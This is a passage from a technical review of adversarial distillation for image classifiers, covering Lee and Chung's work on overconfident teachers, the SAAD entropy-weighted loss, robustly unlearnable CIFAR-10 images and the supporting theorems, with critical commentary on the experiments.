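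The estimate is crude in that it changes only the correct class's logit, so the other classes keep their relative probabilities. If the teacher gives the clean cat image (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and an attack lowers "cat" to 0.3, the estimate is (0.3, 0.47, 0.23), although the teacher's actual probabilities might be (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). This error affects only which input the search picks, because the outer step runs the teacher on that input and uses its actual probabilities as the target.

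The method's accuracy also depends on the size of the box. Lee and Chung use it at 8/255, the distance at which Lee and colleagues found the linear formula accurate for random noise. The formula may be less accurate for a search, which follows directions that change the output much faster than random noise does. The error also grows roughly with the square of the distance, so at the 32/255 radius that gave AdaAD its best result, it could be about sixteen times as large as at 8/255.

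## The view that overconfident teachers do more harm than mistaken ones

The methods so far take the teacher as given and change how the student uses it. In a December 2025 preprint, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, Lee and Chung asked why some robust teachers produce good students while others, often more robust themselves, produce poor ones. They found that the teachers that produced the worst students were almost always right, even on inputs crafted to fool the student. They attribute the poor results to these teachers being too confident in their answers.

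### Robust saturation and the capacity explanation

The puzzle goes back to robust saturation, a fall in student robustness that Zi and colleagues saw with their largest teachers and attributed to the gap in complexity between teacher and student. Their ResNet-18 students were more robust than small teachers, especially one with the same architecture. They called this robust underfitting, because a second round of training with the first network as teacher improved on the first. They advised choosing a moderately large teacher.

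Lee and Chung ran a broader test, using fifteen teachers from the public RobustBench ranking with between 11 million and 366 million parameters. They distilled each into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with six methods (ARD, IAD, RSLAD, AKD, AdaAD, and AdaAD with IGDM). Every teacher had an AutoAttack accuracy above 55%, but no student reached 54%. With RSLAD, the correlation between the teacher's accuracy and the student's is about −0.22, so a teacher's own robustness is a poor predictor of how well its student will do.

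Teacher size does not predict student robustness well either. Four of the teachers are WideResNet-28-10 networks with 36 million parameters each, yet their RSLAD students scored 41.08%, 42.28%, 49.07% and 49.56% under AutoAttack. Another teacher is a ResNet-18, the same size as its student, which reached only 45.33%, while the same network scored 46.46% when trained with TRADES and no teacher. A WideResNet-34-20 teacher with 185 million parameters produced a student that scored 50.58%.

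Still, capacity seems to matter when the training recipe stays the same. Three of the recipes behind the fifteen teachers were used at two sizes each. In all three pairs, the RSLAD student distilled from the smaller teacher was more robust, by 1.63, 3.52 and 5.53 points. The capacity explanation is incomplete, as Lee and Chung say, but their figures don't refute it.

### Four teachers and their students

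To study the difference, Lee and Chung averaged each teacher's student accuracy over the six methods. They call a teacher effective if this average is more than 3 points above the TRADES baseline of 46.46% and ineffective if it is more than 3 points below. Three teachers are effective, three are ineffective, and nine fall in between. Because these labels are based on student accuracy, explaining the difference requires looking at other properties of the teachers.

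The table shows two teachers of each kind, used with RSLAD to train a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10. LTD is the recipe from the previous section, and the other teachers are named after the first authors who published them. The following sections define the measures in the last two columns.

| Teacher | Network | Kind | Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | Student's AutoAttack accuracy | Adversarial variance | Transferable share |
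|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson | WideResNet-94-16 | ineffective | 73.71 | 44.07 | 0.0834 | 0.199 |
| Gowal | WideResNet-28-10 | ineffective | 63.38 | 41.08 | 0.3058 | 0.149 |
| Rebuffi | WideResNet-70-16 | effective | 64.20 | 50.94 | 0.0267 | 0.677 |
| LTD | WideResNet-34-10 | effective | 56.94 | 52.21 | 0.0059 | 0.981 |

The least robust teacher has the most robust student. The Gowal and Rebuffi teachers are within a point of each other, but their students are almost ten points apart.

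Students of ineffective teachers also overfit badly. Lee and Chung measure robust overfitting as the drop in PGD-20 test accuracy from the best epoch to the last. Accuracy usually peaks between epochs 100 and 110, soon after the first cut in the learning rate. The Bartoldson teacher's student then lost 5.44 points by epoch 200, while students of effective teachers lost very little.

The teachers themselves differ in their entropy on student-crafted inputs. For probabilities Tₖ, entropy is

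H(T) = −Σ Tₖ · log Tₖ

The entropy of a teacher's prediction is 0 when one class has all the probability and log C when all C classes are equally likely, which is 2.30 for ten classes. Ineffective teachers have low entropy on most student-crafted inputs, while the entropies of effective teachers vary widely. The two ineffective teachers classify about 99% of the student-crafted training inputs correctly, so their low entropy is not a sign of error.

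A very confident and correct teacher gives the student almost the same target as the hard label. The student's gradient, S − T, is then nearly that of plain adversarial training, so the student should overfit in the same way. The results with the Gowal teacher fit this closely. ResNet-18 students trained with ARD, IAD, RSLAD and AKD reached 40.57% to 40.95% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as the 40.85% from adversarial training without a teacher.

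Lee and Chung link the student's overfitting to the teacher's entropy on student-crafted inputs, but their analysis uses RSLAD, whose target is T(x), the teacher's output on the clean image. The teacher's outputs on the student-crafted inputs never enter the loss, which weakens the link. A teacher that stays confident under attack is probably even more confident on the clean image, and that confidence does reach the student, but the entropy in their histograms measures it only indirectly.

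### Measuring how unstable a student is

Lee and Chung explain the overfitting by extending the classical split of a model's error into bias and variance. Variance measures how much the student's predictions for a given test image would change if it were trained many times, each time on a different sample of images.

For one test image, let p be the student's probabilities at the worst point in the box, and let p̄ be the geometric mean of p over all the training runs, rescaled so that it sums to 1. The expected cross-entropy under attack is then the sum of three terms:

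- noise, −Σ yₖ · log yₖ, the uncertainty in the labels themselves;
- adversarial bias, Σ yₖ · log(yₖ / p̄ₖ), the error of the average prediction;
- adversarial variance, the average over the runs of KL(p, p̄).

With hard labels the noise is zero, and the bias is the negative log of p̄'s probability for the correct class. The split is exact because the cross-entropy depends on p only through log p, and the geometric mean averages log p.

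Suppose two training runs produce students that classify an adversarially perturbed image of a cat. One assigns probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to cat, dog and ship, and the other assigns (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The geometric means are 0.458, 0.346 and 0.1, which sum to 0.905, so normalizing them gives p̄ of about (0.51, 0.38, 0.11). The bias is −log 0.507, or 0.68, and the variance is 0.10. Their sum, 0.78, is the average of the two students' cross-entropies, 0.36 and 1.20. If both students had predicted p̄, the bias would be the same and the variance would be zero.

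Nobody can train on unlimited samples, so Lee and Chung estimate the variance for each teacher as follows:

1. Split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at random into two halves.
2. Distill one student on each half, with the same teacher and the same method.
3. Attack each student on the test images and record its probabilities.
4. Compute the geometric mean of the two students' answers and the average KL divergence from it.
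5. Repeat with a new random split and average the results.

Each figure therefore comes from four students, each trained on only 25,000 images. Using three or five random splits instead of two barely changed the estimates. Splitting the data into five parts instead of two raised them substantially, from 0.3058 to 0.6448 for the Gowal teacher and from 0.0059 to 0.0168 for LTD, but the order of the four teachers never changed.

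Lee and Chung attribute that rise to the smaller training sets, but some of it comes from how the variance is estimated. The variance of two values around their own mean is on average half the true variance, and for five values it is four-fifths, so going from two parts to five should raise the estimate by about 60% even if the students were equally unstable. The absolute figures therefore mean little, but the ranking is reliable.

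The ranking is consistent with the overconfidence account. Teachers with lower entropy on student-crafted inputs had students with higher variance, and those students overfit more. A comparison of four teachers can't establish a cause, because they also differ in size, training data and recipe.

### Adding true labels to a good teacher

An experiment with a single teacher comes closer to a causal test. Lee and Chung mixed the correct label into the answers of the effective Rebuffi teacher, as AKD does, and gradually increased the label's share of the target, which makes the target more confident. For example, with a share of one half, a teacher's answer of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for a cat becomes (0.85, 0.10, 0.05), and its entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.52.

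As the true label's share of the target grew, the student's adversarial variance rose steadily, and so did its robust overfitting. This is the study's strongest evidence that confidence does more harm than error, because adding the true label also makes the target more accurate. If the teacher's mistakes were the main problem, the student should have become more stable.

In AKD, by contrast, giving the true label a 20% share raised the student's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10. Both findings can hold. Maroto and colleagues trained with weight averaging and extra generated images, which both tend to limit overfitting, so a little extra confidence may have harmed their student less. Lee and Chung also used one teacher in this experiment and tracked variance and overfitting rather than AutoAttack accuracy.

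### What makes an adversarial input transferable

Lee and Chung then ask which training images lead to the harmful supervision. They divide the images by whether the attack on the student also works on the teacher. In research on attacks, an adversarial input usually "transfers" when it makes a second network choose the wrong class, but Lee and Chung's definition does not refer to the correct class.

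It compares three answers from the teacher. T(x) is the answer on the clean image and T(x̃) the answer on the student-crafted adversarial input. The third, T(x̂), is the answer on an input x̂ that an attack crafts against the teacher itself. The image is a transferable adversarial sample (TAS) if

KL(T(x), T(x̃)) ≥ KL(T(x̂), T(x̃))

The teacher's answer under the student's attack must be at least as close to its answer under the teacher's own attack as to its answer on the original image. The transferable share in the table of four teachers is the fraction of training images that meet this condition.

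Three invented cases show how this differs from fooling the teacher. In each, the correct class is cat, and the probabilities are for cat, dog and ship.

| T(x) | T(x̂) | T(x̃) | KL(T(x), T(x̃)) | KL(T(x̂), T(x̃)) | Transferable | Teacher right on x̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.48, 0.42, 0.10 | 0.52, 0.38, 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.004 | yes | yes |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.017 | 0.335 | no | yes |
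| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 | 0.512 | 0.887 | no | no |

In the first case, the teacher is right about all three inputs, and the sample is transferable because the student's attack and the teacher's own attack lower the teacher's confidence similarly. In the second, the student's attack barely changes a very confident teacher's prediction. In the third, the student's attack fools the teacher into predicting "ship", although the teacher's own weakness is towards "dog".

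The LTD teacher's share of 0.981 therefore means that nearly every attack on the student shifts the teacher's probabilities roughly as an attack on the teacher would, not that the teacher misclassifies 98% of the student's adversarial inputs. For the Bartoldson teacher, the attack has this effect on only one image in five.

Across all fifteen teachers, the transferable share predicts the student's robustness much better than the teacher's accuracy does. With RSLAD, the share's correlation with the student's AutoAttack accuracy is about 0.90. In each of the three pairs of teachers trained with the same recipe, the smaller teacher has the larger share, so the measure also reflects the effect of teacher size.

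A strong correlation doesn't show which is the cause and which is the effect. The transferable share depends on the student as much as on the teacher, because the student's gradients produce the attack. An overfitted student has probably learned details of individual images that the teacher ignores, and attacks that exploit those details would not affect the teacher, so a low share could be a result of overfitting. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, later placed the shortage of transferable samples among the "symptoms rather than causes" of failure, and looked for the cause in images that the student cannot learn.

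Another of Lee and Chung's experiments is similarly ambiguous. They kept the Gowal teacher and varied the strength of the attack during training, by changing either the number of PGD rounds or the search radius. Stronger attacks gave a larger transferable share and a more robust student, with a correlation of 0.94 between the two. But up to a point, training against stronger attacks makes a network more robust regardless of its effect on transfer.

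### Training on one group at a time

In a more direct test, Lee and Chung trained a ResNet-18 with RSLAD and the Bartoldson teacher on all of CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs. They then divided the training images into groups using the condition above, kept the groups fixed, and continued training on only one group.

| Images after epoch 90 | Number | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
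| All | 50,000 | 84.28 | 44.42 |
| Non-transferable only | 45,161 | 83.93 | 43.05 |
| Transferable only | 4,839 | 80.70 | 44.00 |

The transferable images made up less than a tenth of the dataset, but the student that continued training on them alone was more robust than the one that continued on the rest. It also overfitted less and had lower adversarial variance. This is surprising because adversarial training normally needs a lot of data.

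But the difference between the two groups is just under a point, and neither group did better than the whole dataset. The experiment also has no control group. Transferable images have higher teacher entropy, so a set of 4,839 images chosen for high entropy alone might do as well, and a random set of that size would show how much robustness the first 90 epochs had already produced.

The share was 0.097 at epoch 90, but it is 0.199 for the same teacher and method in the table of four teachers. An image's group therefore depends on when the images are sorted. Lee and Chung point out that many images lie near the boundary of the condition, where chance can move them across it. For this reason, and because discarding images wastes data, they weighted the images instead of selecting them.

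### Weighting each image by the teacher's entropy

Their method, Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (SAAD), multiplies each image's distillation loss by the teacher's entropy on the student-crafted input:

SAAD: average over images of H(T(x̃)) · L

where L is the loss of an existing distillation method. Lee and Chung use AdaAD with the slope-matching term IGDM, replace AdaAD's search with the fast approximation described earlier, and average the student's weights from epoch 95 onwards.

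The weight is entropy, not transferability, because finding x̂ would require a separate attack on the large teacher for every image. Lee and Chung support the substitution with a bound. If m is the smallest probability in T(x̂), then

KL(T(x), T(x̃)) − KL(T(x̂), T(x̃)) ≥ H(T(x̃)) + log m

The sign of the left side decides whether the image is transferable. Higher entropy raises the lower bound on the left side, but never above zero. With C classes, the entropy is at most log C and m is at most 1/C, so the right side is at most log C − log C = 0. The bound therefore can't prove that any particular image is clearly transferable. Lee and Chung concede that it becomes uninformative for overconfident teachers, and they treat the weight as a heuristic that rests on experiments.

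The experiments moderately support this view. With the Gowal teacher, a transferable image has higher entropy than a non-transferable one in about 77% of random pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Entropy on the attacked image also works better than entropy on the clean one. Weighting by clean entropy gave 48.11% accuracy under AutoAttack with the Bartoldson teacher and 47.85% with the Gowal teacher, while SAAD gave 50.34% and 50.35%.

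SAAD almost ignores images on which the teacher is very confident, although the teacher is nearly always right about them. A variant, SAAD-C, uses those images for clean accuracy instead:

SAAD-C: SAAD + average over images of b · (1 − H(T(x̃)) / log C) · KL(S(x), T(x))

The constant b is 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on the harder datasets. Dividing the entropy by log C scales it to between 0 and 1, so an image's weight in the clean term falls as its weight in the robust term rises.

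Two attacked images of cats illustrate the effect of the weights. With three classes, log C is 1.10, and b is 0.2. The table also gives α, the weight IAD would assign to the teacher with its usual exponent of 0.1.

| Teacher's answer on x̃ (cat, dog, ship) | Entropy | SAAD weight | Clean-term weight in SAAD-C | IAD's α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.89 |

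SAAD gives the second image eight times the weight of the first, although the teacher is wrong about the second and right about the first. IAD gives the first image more weight because its weight depends on the probability of the correct class, whereas SAAD's weight doesn't depend on which class is correct.

This would be a bad rule if high entropy usually meant a wrong answer. Lee and Chung tested this on the 20% of student-crafted inputs with the highest entropy, and both ineffective teachers classified more than 94% of them correctly. However, a teacher that is unsure more often probably makes more mistakes, and the test did not include an effective teacher.

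SAAD also doesn't rescale its per-image weights to average 1, so a confident teacher shrinks the whole loss and the student's updates. Weight decay, which pulls the student's parameters towards zero, then has a relatively larger effect. Part of SAAD's stability could come from this change of scale, and a run that gives every image the same weight, equal to SAAD's average, would show how much.

### The gains and what produces them

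Lee and Chung tested SAAD with teachers that existing methods handle badly. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy, averaged over three runs. The Wang teachers are WideResNets of two sizes. The student on Tiny-ImageNet is a PreActResNet-18.

| Student and dataset | Teacher | TRADES, no teacher | AdaAD with IGDM | SAAD | SAAD-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson | 46.46 | 44.94 | 50.34 | 50.14 |
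| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Gowal | 46.46 | 44.76 | 50.35 | 49.72 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | Bartoldson | 46.50 | 43.57 | 49.88 | 49.34 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | Gowal | 46.50 | 44.83 | 48.29 | 48.08 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Wang | 22.32 | 24.81 | 27.58 | 27.21 |
| PreActResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | Wang | 13.33 | 22.52 | 23.42 | 22.69 |

AdaAD with IGDM is the best of the six earlier distillation methods in every row, but it does worse than TRADES on CIFAR-10. SAAD beats AdaAD with IGDM by 3.46 to 6.31 points on CIFAR-10, 2.77 on CIFAR-100 and 0.90 on Tiny-ImageNet. SAAD's standard deviations are between 0.08 and 0.23 points, so chance in training can't account for these leads. SAAD's students also did better on a benchmark of shifted images and unfamiliar attacks, scoring 27.19% against six attack types outside their training, compared with 24.83% for AdaAD with IGDM.

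Much of SAAD's lead comes from weight averaging, which the baselines in the table do not use. When Lee and Chung added it to every method, with the Gowal teacher and a ResNet-18 student, AdaAD with IGDM rose from 44.76% to 48.18%, and SAAD's lead over it fell from 5.59 points to 2.17. The entropy weights are the main remaining difference between the two methods.

The choice of checkpoint probably matters too. The baselines' scores are low enough to suggest that the table uses the final checkpoint, after overfitting has reduced robustness. With the Bartoldson teacher, RSLAD's student ended at 47.17% under PGD-20 after losing 5.44 points, so its peak was near 52.6%. SAAD's student ended at 53.39% after losing 0.93 points, so its peak was near 54.3%. SAAD's final lead of 6.2 points over RSLAD would then be about 1.7 points at the peak. SAAD mostly prevents the late decline, and early stopping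 would recover a large part of the same loss without any reweighting.

The adversarial variance with this teacher fell from 0.0834 to 0.0385 under SAAD, and the transferable share rose from 0.199 to 0.326. The teacher was the same in both runs, so the share depends on the student's training as well as on the teacher.

Adding the entropy weights to ARD, RSLAD and AdaAD with the Gowal teacher also raised accuracy under the C&W attack by 7 to 8.3 points, but lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 to 2.4 points. SAAD has lower clean accuracy than AdaAD with IGDM in all four CIFAR-10 settings, by up to 3.53 points. SAAD-C has higher clean accuracy than both, but its AutoAttack accuracy is 0.20 to 0.63 points lower than SAAD's.

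SAAD-C is sensitive to its constant b, however. With the Gowal teacher, b = 0.2 gave 86.39% clean accuracy and 49.72% AutoAttack accuracy. Raising b to 0.3 increased clean accuracy to 88.13% but reduced AutoAttack accuracy to 42.65%. Lee and Chung chose 0.2 through a small search for high clean accuracy with comparable robustness.

Lee and Chung say in their abstract that the reweighting requires no extra computation. This is true of the weight itself, which needs only an output that AdaAD already computes, but the full method is still slow. On their hardware it completed 4.83 passes over CIFAR-10 per hour, so 200 passes take about 41 hours, compared with 11 hours for ARD and 171 for AdaAD with IGDM.

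With an effective teacher, the weights made almost no difference. When Lee and Chung used the larger LTD network, a WideResNet-34-20, as the teacher, SAAD reached 52.69% and AdaAD with IGDM reached 52.55%. They present this as a strength, because users often can't tell in advance which kind of teacher they have and SAAD does no harm with either. When users can choose, though, replacing the teacher improves robustness more than reweighting it. A ResNet-18 student trained with SAAD on the 73.71% Bartoldson teacher is still less robust, at 50.34%, than one trained with plain RSLAD on the 56.94% LTD teacher, at 52.21%.

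## Training images the student cannot learn, and why an unsure teacher helps

SAAD's results suggest that a teacher's confidence does more damage on some images than on others, but do not show which images or why. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (ICML 2026), Lee and Chung argue that these are a fixed group of training images that a small network misclassifies under attack, whatever the training method. A teacher that is confident about these images drives the student to memorise them, which reduces robustness on new images, whereas an unsure teacher lets the student avoid memorising them.

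One of their experiments shows that a teacher no larger than its student can still do harm. They trained a ResNet-18 adversarially for 200 passes and saved its weights twice, once when robust test accuracy peaked (usually between passes 100 and 120) and once at the end, after it had overfitted. Each saved network then taught a new ResNet-18 with ARD. The peak teacher reduced the student's robust overfitting, and the overfitted teacher made it worse. Since both teachers came from the same training run, the main difference was that the later one had kept fitting its hardest training images, so it was probably more confident about them.

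### Finding the images that every run gets wrong

Lee and Chung identified the hard images for each student architecture as follows:

1. Train the architecture with six methods: adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with each of the four teachers compared in the previous section (Bartoldson, Gowal, Rebuffi and LTD).
2. Repeat each method with ten random seeds, which gives 60 networks.
3. Keep each network's weights from the pass with the highest robust test accuracy, before overfitting sets in.
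4. Attack all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with ten rounds of PGD and record which ones each network still classifies correctly.
5. Call an image robustly unlearnable if all 60 networks get it wrong, and learnable if all 60 get it right.

| Student | Unlearnable | Learnable | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 19,385 | 21,636 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 | 22,884 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 | 28,693 |
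| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 | 32,044 |

An unlearnable set this large cannot arise by chance. Even if each network missed 60% of the training images at random, the probability that all 60 networks would miss a given image would be about 5 in 100 trillion. The networks must share a weakness on these images, which make up 18% of the training set for MobileNetV2, 10% for ResNet-18 and 3% for the two WideResNets.

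Larger networks learn many of the images that smaller ones cannot, which suggests that the images are not simply corrupt. But the number of unlearnable images depends on the training method as well as the architecture. Ten adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10 networks shared 2,608 failures, while ten distilled from the LTD teacher shared 9,682, so the same architecture can fit thousands of images under hard labels that it does not fit under a less confident teacher. The strict rule also makes the unlearnable set smaller when the 60 networks differ more. The learnable set is smaller for the WideResNets than for ResNet-18 as well, so part of the drop in unlearnable images may come from greater disagreement between runs.

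The paper gives the same pair of figures for WideResNet-34-10, 1,559 and 16,397, on CIFAR-100 as well, so one of the two tables probably contains a copying error. The other CIFAR-100 results follow the same trend, with 14,727 unlearnable images for MobileNetV2 and 6,867 for ResNet-18. On Tiny-ImageNet, 30 PreActResNet-18 networks all failed on 25,391 of the 100,000 training images.

Lee and Chung also examined how a ResNet-18 represents these images. They adjusted random pixels until the network's last internal layer responded as it did to a chosen training image under attack. This produced recognisable objects for learnable images, but noise or distorted shapes for unlearnable ones. The pictures are consistent with the network extracting no usable features from the unlearnable images, though they would probably look odd for any image that a network misclassifies.

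### A student that cannot see one of the features

Dong, Xu and colleagues, in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021), had already attributed robust overfitting to excessive memorisation of hard labels. Lee and Chung add a theory of where this memorisation happens and how a teacher can start or prevent it. They prove their results for a simplified problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1.

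Each image consists of several patches, and each patch is a list of d numbers. One patch carries the signal, and the others contain random noise unrelated to the label y. The signal patch is A·y·u in a learnable image and A·y·v in an unlearnable one, where A is the signal's strength and u and v are perpendicular vectors.

**The student.** The student is a two-layer network with weight vectors w₁, w₂ and so on, called filters. Its output is

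f(X) = Σ (wᵣ · xₚ)³, summed over all filters r and patches p

The sign of f(X) gives the predicted class. Training keeps every filter perpendicular to v, so the signal patch of an unlearnable image adds exactly zero to the output, and the student can detect only the image's noise.

The good and bad teachers are both robust, ignore the noise and classify learnable images correctly with a large margin, y·f(X) ≥ Γ. They differ only on unlearnable images. The good teacher doesn't use v, so its output on these images is 0 and it gives each class a probability of 0.5. The bad teacher uses v and is confidently correct, with a margin of at least Γ. It is the better classifier, and is bad only for teaching this student.

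During training, the attack can change only the signal patch, and only along that patch's own direction. It weakens the signal in a learnable image from A to A − ε. In an unlearnable image, it has no effect on the student because the student does not respond to v.

This restriction on the attack comes from Li and Li's *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023), which used it to study training without a teacher. They split a network's response to an image into a part from the true feature and a part from that image's noise. The network classifies the image correctly whenever the sum of the two favours the right class, so it can fit a training image through noise alone.

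### Why a probability of 0.5 leaves no lasting push

As in RSLAD, the distillation loss uses the teacher's answer on the clean image as the target for the student on the attacked one. With two classes, the loss for one image is

q · log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) + (1 − q) · log(1 + eᶻ)

where q is the teacher's probability for the correct class and z = y·f(X̃) is the student's margin on the attacked image. Its derivative with respect to z is p − q, where p is the student's own probability for the correct class. This is the same difference between student and teacher that drives distillation with more classes. A negative value means that training raises the student's margin.

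| Student's probability p | Good teacher, q = 0.5 | Bad teacher, q = 0.99 | Hard label, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.10 | −0.59 | −0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.49 | −0.50 |
| 0.6 | +0.10 | −0.39 | −0.40 |
| 0.9 | +0.40 | −0.09 | −0.10 |

On an unlearnable image the student starts near p = 0.5, because it receives only noise. With the good teacher, the gradient there is almost zero, and if p drifts either way, the gradient pulls it back. With the bad teacher, the gradient pushes p in one direction until the student is nearly as confident as the teacher, much as a hard label would. The difference between the bad teacher and a hard label shrinks as the teacher's margin grows, and under the theory's conditions it is at most e^(−cd) for some constant c.

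That push has to go somewhere, and only the noise patches are available. If ξ is a noise patch of an unlearnable image, one training step changes filter wᵣ by

(3η/N) · (q − p) · (wᵣ · ξ)² · y · ξ

where η is the learning rate and N the number of training images. With a hard label or a bad teacher, q − p stays positive, so every step makes the filter respond more strongly to ξ in favour of the label. The squared term makes the growth feed on itself, slowly at first and then quickly. With the good teacher, q − p changes sign whenever the student's prediction crosses 0.5, so the steps do not add up.

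### The two dichotomy theorems

Lee and Chung prove one theorem for adversarial training and one for distillation. Each has a case where the student becomes robust and a case where it overfits. In the table, s is the size of the student's initial weights, σ is the size of the noise, and ≳ and ≲ ignore constants and logarithmic factors. Every statement holds with high probability.

| Training | Learned signal, largest wᵣ · u | Response to training noise, wᵣ · ξ | Robust test error |
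|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, learnable images only | ≳ 1/A | ≲ s·σ·√d for every noise patch | tends to 0 |
| Adversarial training, a few unlearnable images | ≳ 1/A | ≳ 1 in the label's direction, on at least one unlearnable image | at least about 1/2 |
| Distillation, good teacher | ≳ 1/A | ≲ s·σ·√d for every noise patch | tends to 0 |
| Distillation, bad teacher | ≳ 1/A | ≳ 1 in the label's direction, on at least one unlearnable image | at least about 1/2 |

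With two equally common classes, an error of one half is no better than guessing. All the test images carry the learnable signal, because the student could not classify images without it. The student learns that signal in all four rows but still fails under attack in two of them.

The proof follows the student through training:

1. **The signal comes first.** Every learnable image contains u, so their gradients all point the same way. At least one filter aligns with u after roughly 1/(η·A³·s) steps.
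2. **The learnable images go quiet.** Once the student classifies them with a large margin, their gradients shrink, and their total remaining effect on the weights stays bounded.
3. **The unlearnable images keep pushing.** Their margins are still near zero. Under a hard label or a bad teacher, the student comes to respond strongly to the noise of at least one of them after roughly N/(η·s·σ³·d^1.5) steps. This takes longer than learning the signal because each noise patch occurs in only one of the N images.
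4. **The attacker uses the memorised noise.** At test time, the attacker scales the memorised patch to fit the search radius and adds it to every noise patch of a new image, with the sign that works against the correct class. The student's response outweighs the signal.

The order of steps 1 and 3 depends on N·A³/(σ³·d^1.5), which the theorems require to be large. The guarantee for the good teacher holds only up to a certain number of training steps, which is past the point where memorising begins under a bad teacher.

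Real networks show a pattern like the one in step 4. Lee and Chung compared the best and last checkpoints of adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on the CIFAR-10 test images. On average over ten seeds, only the best checkpoint classified 10.21% of the test images correctly under PGD-20, and only the last did so for another 3.30%. With TRADES, the figures were 7.32% and 3.72%. Without an attack, the last checkpoint still classified more than 95% of the lost images correctly, so overfitting had mainly removed the networks' resistance to perturbation on these images.

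### How much the theory depends on its assumptions

The theory's most obvious gap is that it assumes small networks fail on certain images, by forcing the student to ignore the feature v, and does not explain why they fail. A real student of limited size might learn the feature partly or late, and a confident teacher might even help.

A simulation by Lee and Chung also assumes that the student cannot learn some images, so it tests the mathematics and not this assumption. They trained the two-layer student on 200 artificial images, each with four patches of 100 numbers. With hard labels or a bad teacher, its robust accuracy reached 100% on the training images but fell sharply on new ones as the share of unlearnable images grew. With a good teacher, robust test accuracy stayed high throughout. The theorems require d, the count of numbers per patch, to be larger than roughly the square of N,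 the number of training images. That would be 40,000 here, so the simulation also suggests that the effect holds well outside the conditions of the proof.

The restricted training attack is a more serious problem. It leaves the noise alone but the test attack does not, so the student is tested on an attack it was not trained against. Lee and Chung present the restriction as an idealisation that strengthens their case, since the student fails even when the training attack leaves the noise alone. But the theorems also assume a search radius well above the size of any value in the noise patches, so an unrestricted training attack could flip the sign of every noise patch in an unlearnable image. Any response the student had memorised would then count against it, and memorising noise would no longer lower the training loss. Real networks do fit hard training images under unrestricted attacks,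 so they must memorise in a different way from the student in the proof.

The number of unlearnable images also differs. The theorems allow at most a multiple of log d, which is a vanishing share of a large training set, but a tenth of CIFAR-10 is unlearnable for a ResNet-18.

The two-class case makes uncertainty simpler than it is in practice. With two classes, an unsure teacher's target matches the output of a student that has learned nothing about the image. When there are ten classes, a teacher can split its probability between cat and dog and rule out everything else. If the student gives each class 0.1 and the teacher gives cat and dog 0.5 each, the gradient is −0.4 on each of those two logits and +0.1 on each of the other eight. The teacher is unsure whether the image shows a cat or a dog, but it still pushes the student towards an answer that the student may only be able to reach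 by memorising.

The bad teacher is confidently right about every training image, and both teachers are right about all the learnable ones, so the theorems do not cover a teacher that is confidently wrong. In the model, such a teacher would probably make the student memorise the noise of an unlearnable image in favour of the wrong class, since the noise carries no information about the label. Confident errors on learnable images would instead work against the signal itself.

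### Adding unlearnable images to CIFAR-10

To test the theory on photographs, Lee and Chung built training sets from the images they had identified as learnable or unlearnable for ResNet-18. They started with only learnable images and replaced a growing share of them, up to 20%, with unlearnable ones. On each set they trained a ResNet-18 in three ways: adversarial training, distillation from a bad teacher (Gowal), and distillation from a good teacher (LTD).

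The results, reported only in plots, resemble those of the simulation. With adversarial training and with the Gowal teacher, robust test accuracy fell as the share of unlearnable images rose, and the gap between training and test accuracy widened. With the LTD teacher, robust test accuracy remained stable even when 20% of the images were unlearnable. Its student's robust accuracy on the training images levelled off below 100%, as expected if the student did not fit the unlearnable images.

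Replacing images also removes useful ones, but this can't explain the decline, because the LTD student lost the same images and kept its robustness. The experiment is weaker evidence that the teachers' confidence matters, because the teachers again differ in other ways too. A cleaner test would take one teacher and flatten or sharpen its probabilities on the unlearnable images alone. Adding images from the middle group, which only some networks learn, would also help show whether the harm is specific to images that no network learns.

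A second test varies the search radius. A smaller radius makes the task easier, so fewer images are unlearnable and the choice of teacher should matter less. For each radius, the table gives the number of unlearnable images for ResNet-18 and the student's robust test accuracy with each of the four teachers. The number beside each teacher's name is its entropy on the unlearnable images.

| Search radius | Unlearnable images | LTD (1.906) | Rebuffi (1.582) | Bartoldson (0.872) | Gowal (0.198) |
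|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.18 | 81.42 | 79.89 | 79.46 |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.03 | 71.13 | 66.70 | 65.47 |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.37 | 62.12 | 55.05 | 52.34 |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.47 | 53.48 | 44.39 | 41.85 |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.11 | 44.46 | 37.27 | 35.31 |

From 4/255 upwards, the students rank in the same order as their teachers' entropies. The gap between the LTD and Gowal students is 0.72 points at 2/255, where almost no images are unlearnable, and 13.62 points at 8/255. This fits the theory well, although training at a very small radius is also close to ordinary training, which overfits much less. The result at 4/255 is harder to explain, because the gap is already 6.56 points when only 1.3% of the images are unlearnable. The teacher's confidence on hard images outside the strict unlearnable set probably matters too.

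### Choosing a teacher by its uncertainty

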